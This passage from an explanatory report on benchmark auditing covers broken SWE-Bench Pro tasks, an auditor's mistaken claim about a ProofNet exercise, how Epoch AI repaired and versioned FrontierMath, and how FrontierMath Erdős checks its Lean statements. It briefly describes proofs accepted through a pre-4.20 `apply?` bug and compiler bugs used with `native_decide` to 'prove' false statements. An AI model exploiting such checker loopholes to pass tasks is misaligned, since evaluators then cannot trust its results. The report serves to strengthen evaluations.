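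Models can pass broken tasks, so having 30% of the tasks broken would not cap scores at 70%. The best reported score is 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% are broken, that system must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
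| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is that tests check too little | 30 | 69 |

Tests that check too little make a task easier, but that explains only part of this. Even if the system passed every task with such tests, it must have passed at least 26 others by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers'. A model may infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or reproduce the original developers' solution from its training data. Some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought.

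A "broken" task may therefore still be solvable, so subtracting the broken share from 100% does not give a ceiling on scores, whereas subtracting the share of unprovable Lean statements does. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a ProofNet exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook as their main example of a missing assumption. Let T be a linear map from a finite-dimensional vector space V to a vector space W. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional. They mistakenly write that the theorem needs this assumption.

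It does not. Take a basis of the null space and extend it to a basis of V. Let U be the span of the added vectors. U and the null space share only zero, because the combined basis is independent. Every vector v in V is a sum n + u, with n in the null space and u in U, so T(v) = T(n) + T(u) = T(u). So every value of T is a value of T on U.

This argument works in any dimension. In infinite dimensions, extending the basis uses the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is true, provable, and more general than the textbook's.

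The argument does need the scalars to form a field, as they do in the Lean version. With integers as scalars, the claim can fail, as it does for the map that sends each integer to its remainder modulo 2. The null space of this map is the even numbers, and every non-zero subgroup of the integers contains a non-zero even number. So U could only be {0}, which the map sends to 0, but the map also takes the value 1.

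A strict reviewer could still object that the Lean statement departs from its source, but the statement is provable without the missing assumption and should not be counted as unprovable. FormalMATH makes a similar mistake when it calls the missing order of four points on a circle a critical omission, though the order follows from the other assumptions.

In formal mathematics, an auditor who believes that an assumption is essential can test this by looking for a counterexample without it and having Lean check the result. The certified findings of Ammanamanchi and colleagues were checked this way, but the Axler example came from reading the text. Auditors of final-answer and coding benchmarks usually have no such proof and must rely on second opinions, which can differ considerably. The two SWE-Bench Pro reviews started from the same 286 flagged tasks but differed by 49 in the number they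 called broken.

### Correcting items and re-running models

The right repair depends on the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing statements more carefully won't fix a bug in the proof checker, nor will restricting the prover's tactics fix a missing assumption. If a faulty statement omits something, the missing content has to be added. If it misrepresents the source, it has to be translated again.

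Correcting a flawed problem is usually better than removing it, because correction preserves the benchmark's range of topics and difficulty. Removing problems that every model failed also raises every score automatically. Removal makes sense when a problem has no clear intended meaning, or when nobody can establish the right answer with reasonable effort.

After a benchmark is corrected, its old scores no longer describe it. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how Epoch AI handled faults it found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch re-graded the answers models had already given and found five correct. The other was in the problem statement, which made the old answers of little use, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two solved it.

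The 10% cutoff saved money and probably had little effect on accuracy, since a model below the cutoff would seldom solve such a problem. At worst, it understated a weak model's score by one problem in 48, or about 2 percentage points.

The same changelog describes a misstated public problem. Several models correctly answered the problem as written but were marked wrong because the answer key was for the intended problem. An auditor can catch this kind of fault by checking the models' answers against the problem statement as well as the key.

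Editors can sometimes reduce reruns further on a formal benchmark. If they repair a false statement, every prover needs a new attempt, because none could have proved the old version. If they strengthen a weakened statement, they should first rerun the provers that solved the old version. Any proof of the stronger statement would also yield the weaker one, so a prover that failed the weak version would probably fail the strong one. Editors can also check the saved proofs against the new statement, since some will still work.

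Developers eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody can re-run them on the repaired benchmark. Their scores should stay labeled with the old version, and a progress chart should not connect them to scores on the new version without marking the change.

### Version numbers, library versions and records

Epoch AI keeps version 1 of FrontierMath online beside version 2, with a dated changelog. It raised the version number to 1.1.4 after the January repairs. An earlier update, 1.1.0, allowed models ten times as many tokens but didn't change the problems. Numbering such changes is sensible because a higher token limit can raise a score as much as a correction can. With miniF2F, readers often can't tell which of several forks a paper used.

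A formal benchmark also depends on its software. Lean 4 had its first stable release in September 2023, and new versions follow every few months. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a benchmark can stop compiling within months of its release, and that a quick fix may change what a statement means. The remedy is to pin the versions by recording the exact Lean release and Mathlib state and evaluating every prover with them.

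Pinning an old release also preserves its bugs. The invalid DeepSeek proofs mentioned earlier relied on `apply?`, a search tactic that in versions before 4.20 could report success although no complete proof had passed the kernel. A team that pins such a version can still check the finished proofs with a separate, patched tool.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend listing the axioms behind every accepted proof. The list exposes proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, because the tactic adds an extra axiom. Such proofs rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and people have used known compiler bugs to "prove" false statements.

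A useful audit record would include, for each changed item, the old and new text, the type of fault, the evidence for it, and the effect on each model's result. Others could then dispute a correction, as with the Axler exercise. EconoTimes reports that Yue and Vance published their comparison data and code for this purpose. Owners of private benchmarks can't be as open. Epoch's changelog for version 2 gives only the number of problems corrected and removed. A detailed record would reveal problems that Epoch wants to keep out of training data.

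Benchmark users often have no audit to consult. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an auditing initiative called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that it should give people a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It sorts reviewed benchmarks into three categories: verified, flawed, and not enough information. The last category is valuable because people can otherwise assume that an unexamined benchmark is sound. Users will still need the details behind each verdict, because the verdict alone can't show whether the flaws raise or lower scores.

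### How FrontierMath Erdős checks its statements

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, is a formal benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website of Erdős problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. Fifty of the Lean statements come from the formal-conjectures collection. When the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. An automatic translation pipeline produced the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

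Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the 18 new statements are fairly simple and passed an initial check, but warns that the team are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. The team were seeking further expert review. The 50 older statements deserve the same caution, because contributors have fixed many mistranslations in the collection they come from.

A model can solve an item by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, then applies the strict procedure described earlier. It compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, requires every definition behind the statement to match, and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator would not detect a mistake in the trusted copy.

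Accepting disproofs changes how a translation error affects the score. On an ordinary formal benchmark, an accidentally false statement looks like a problem that is too hard. On this benchmark, a prover can refute the statement and get credit, so the error raises the score and could look like a mathematical breakthrough. But the error is also easier to find, because solutions are rare and mathematicians want to read them.

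GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 74 shows what such a reading involves. The problem concerns infinite graphs in which the subgraph on any n vertices can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. It asks whether, however slowly f grows, some such graph needs infinitely many colours to give neighbouring vertices different colours. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the disproof shows that three colours are always enough if f grows slowly enough, which settles the question Erdős and his coauthors asked. If the disproof had relied on an empty graph or on n = 0, it would have suggested that the problem was stated incorrectly.

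Astra solved 2 conjectures in the official run and 5 across all attempts. Epoch tried 56 of the other 63 two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, without finding a proof or a disproof. These failed attempts would probably have exposed a translation error that made a statement trivially true or false, but they would not have exposed one that turned a conjecture into a different hard problem.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Because this is not a yes-or-no question, the benchmark splits it into three conjectures, one for each value. Proving any one would immediately disprove the other two, so a single discovery could be worth 3 of the 68 items, or 4.4 percentage points.

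Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by October 29. The page lists each solution, and for Epoch's own attempts it gives the model and date, with links to the proof and full transcript where Epoch has published them. The list also helps keep later comparisons fair, because a new model may have learned a public solution in training. Epoch leaves out the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compares all models on the rest.
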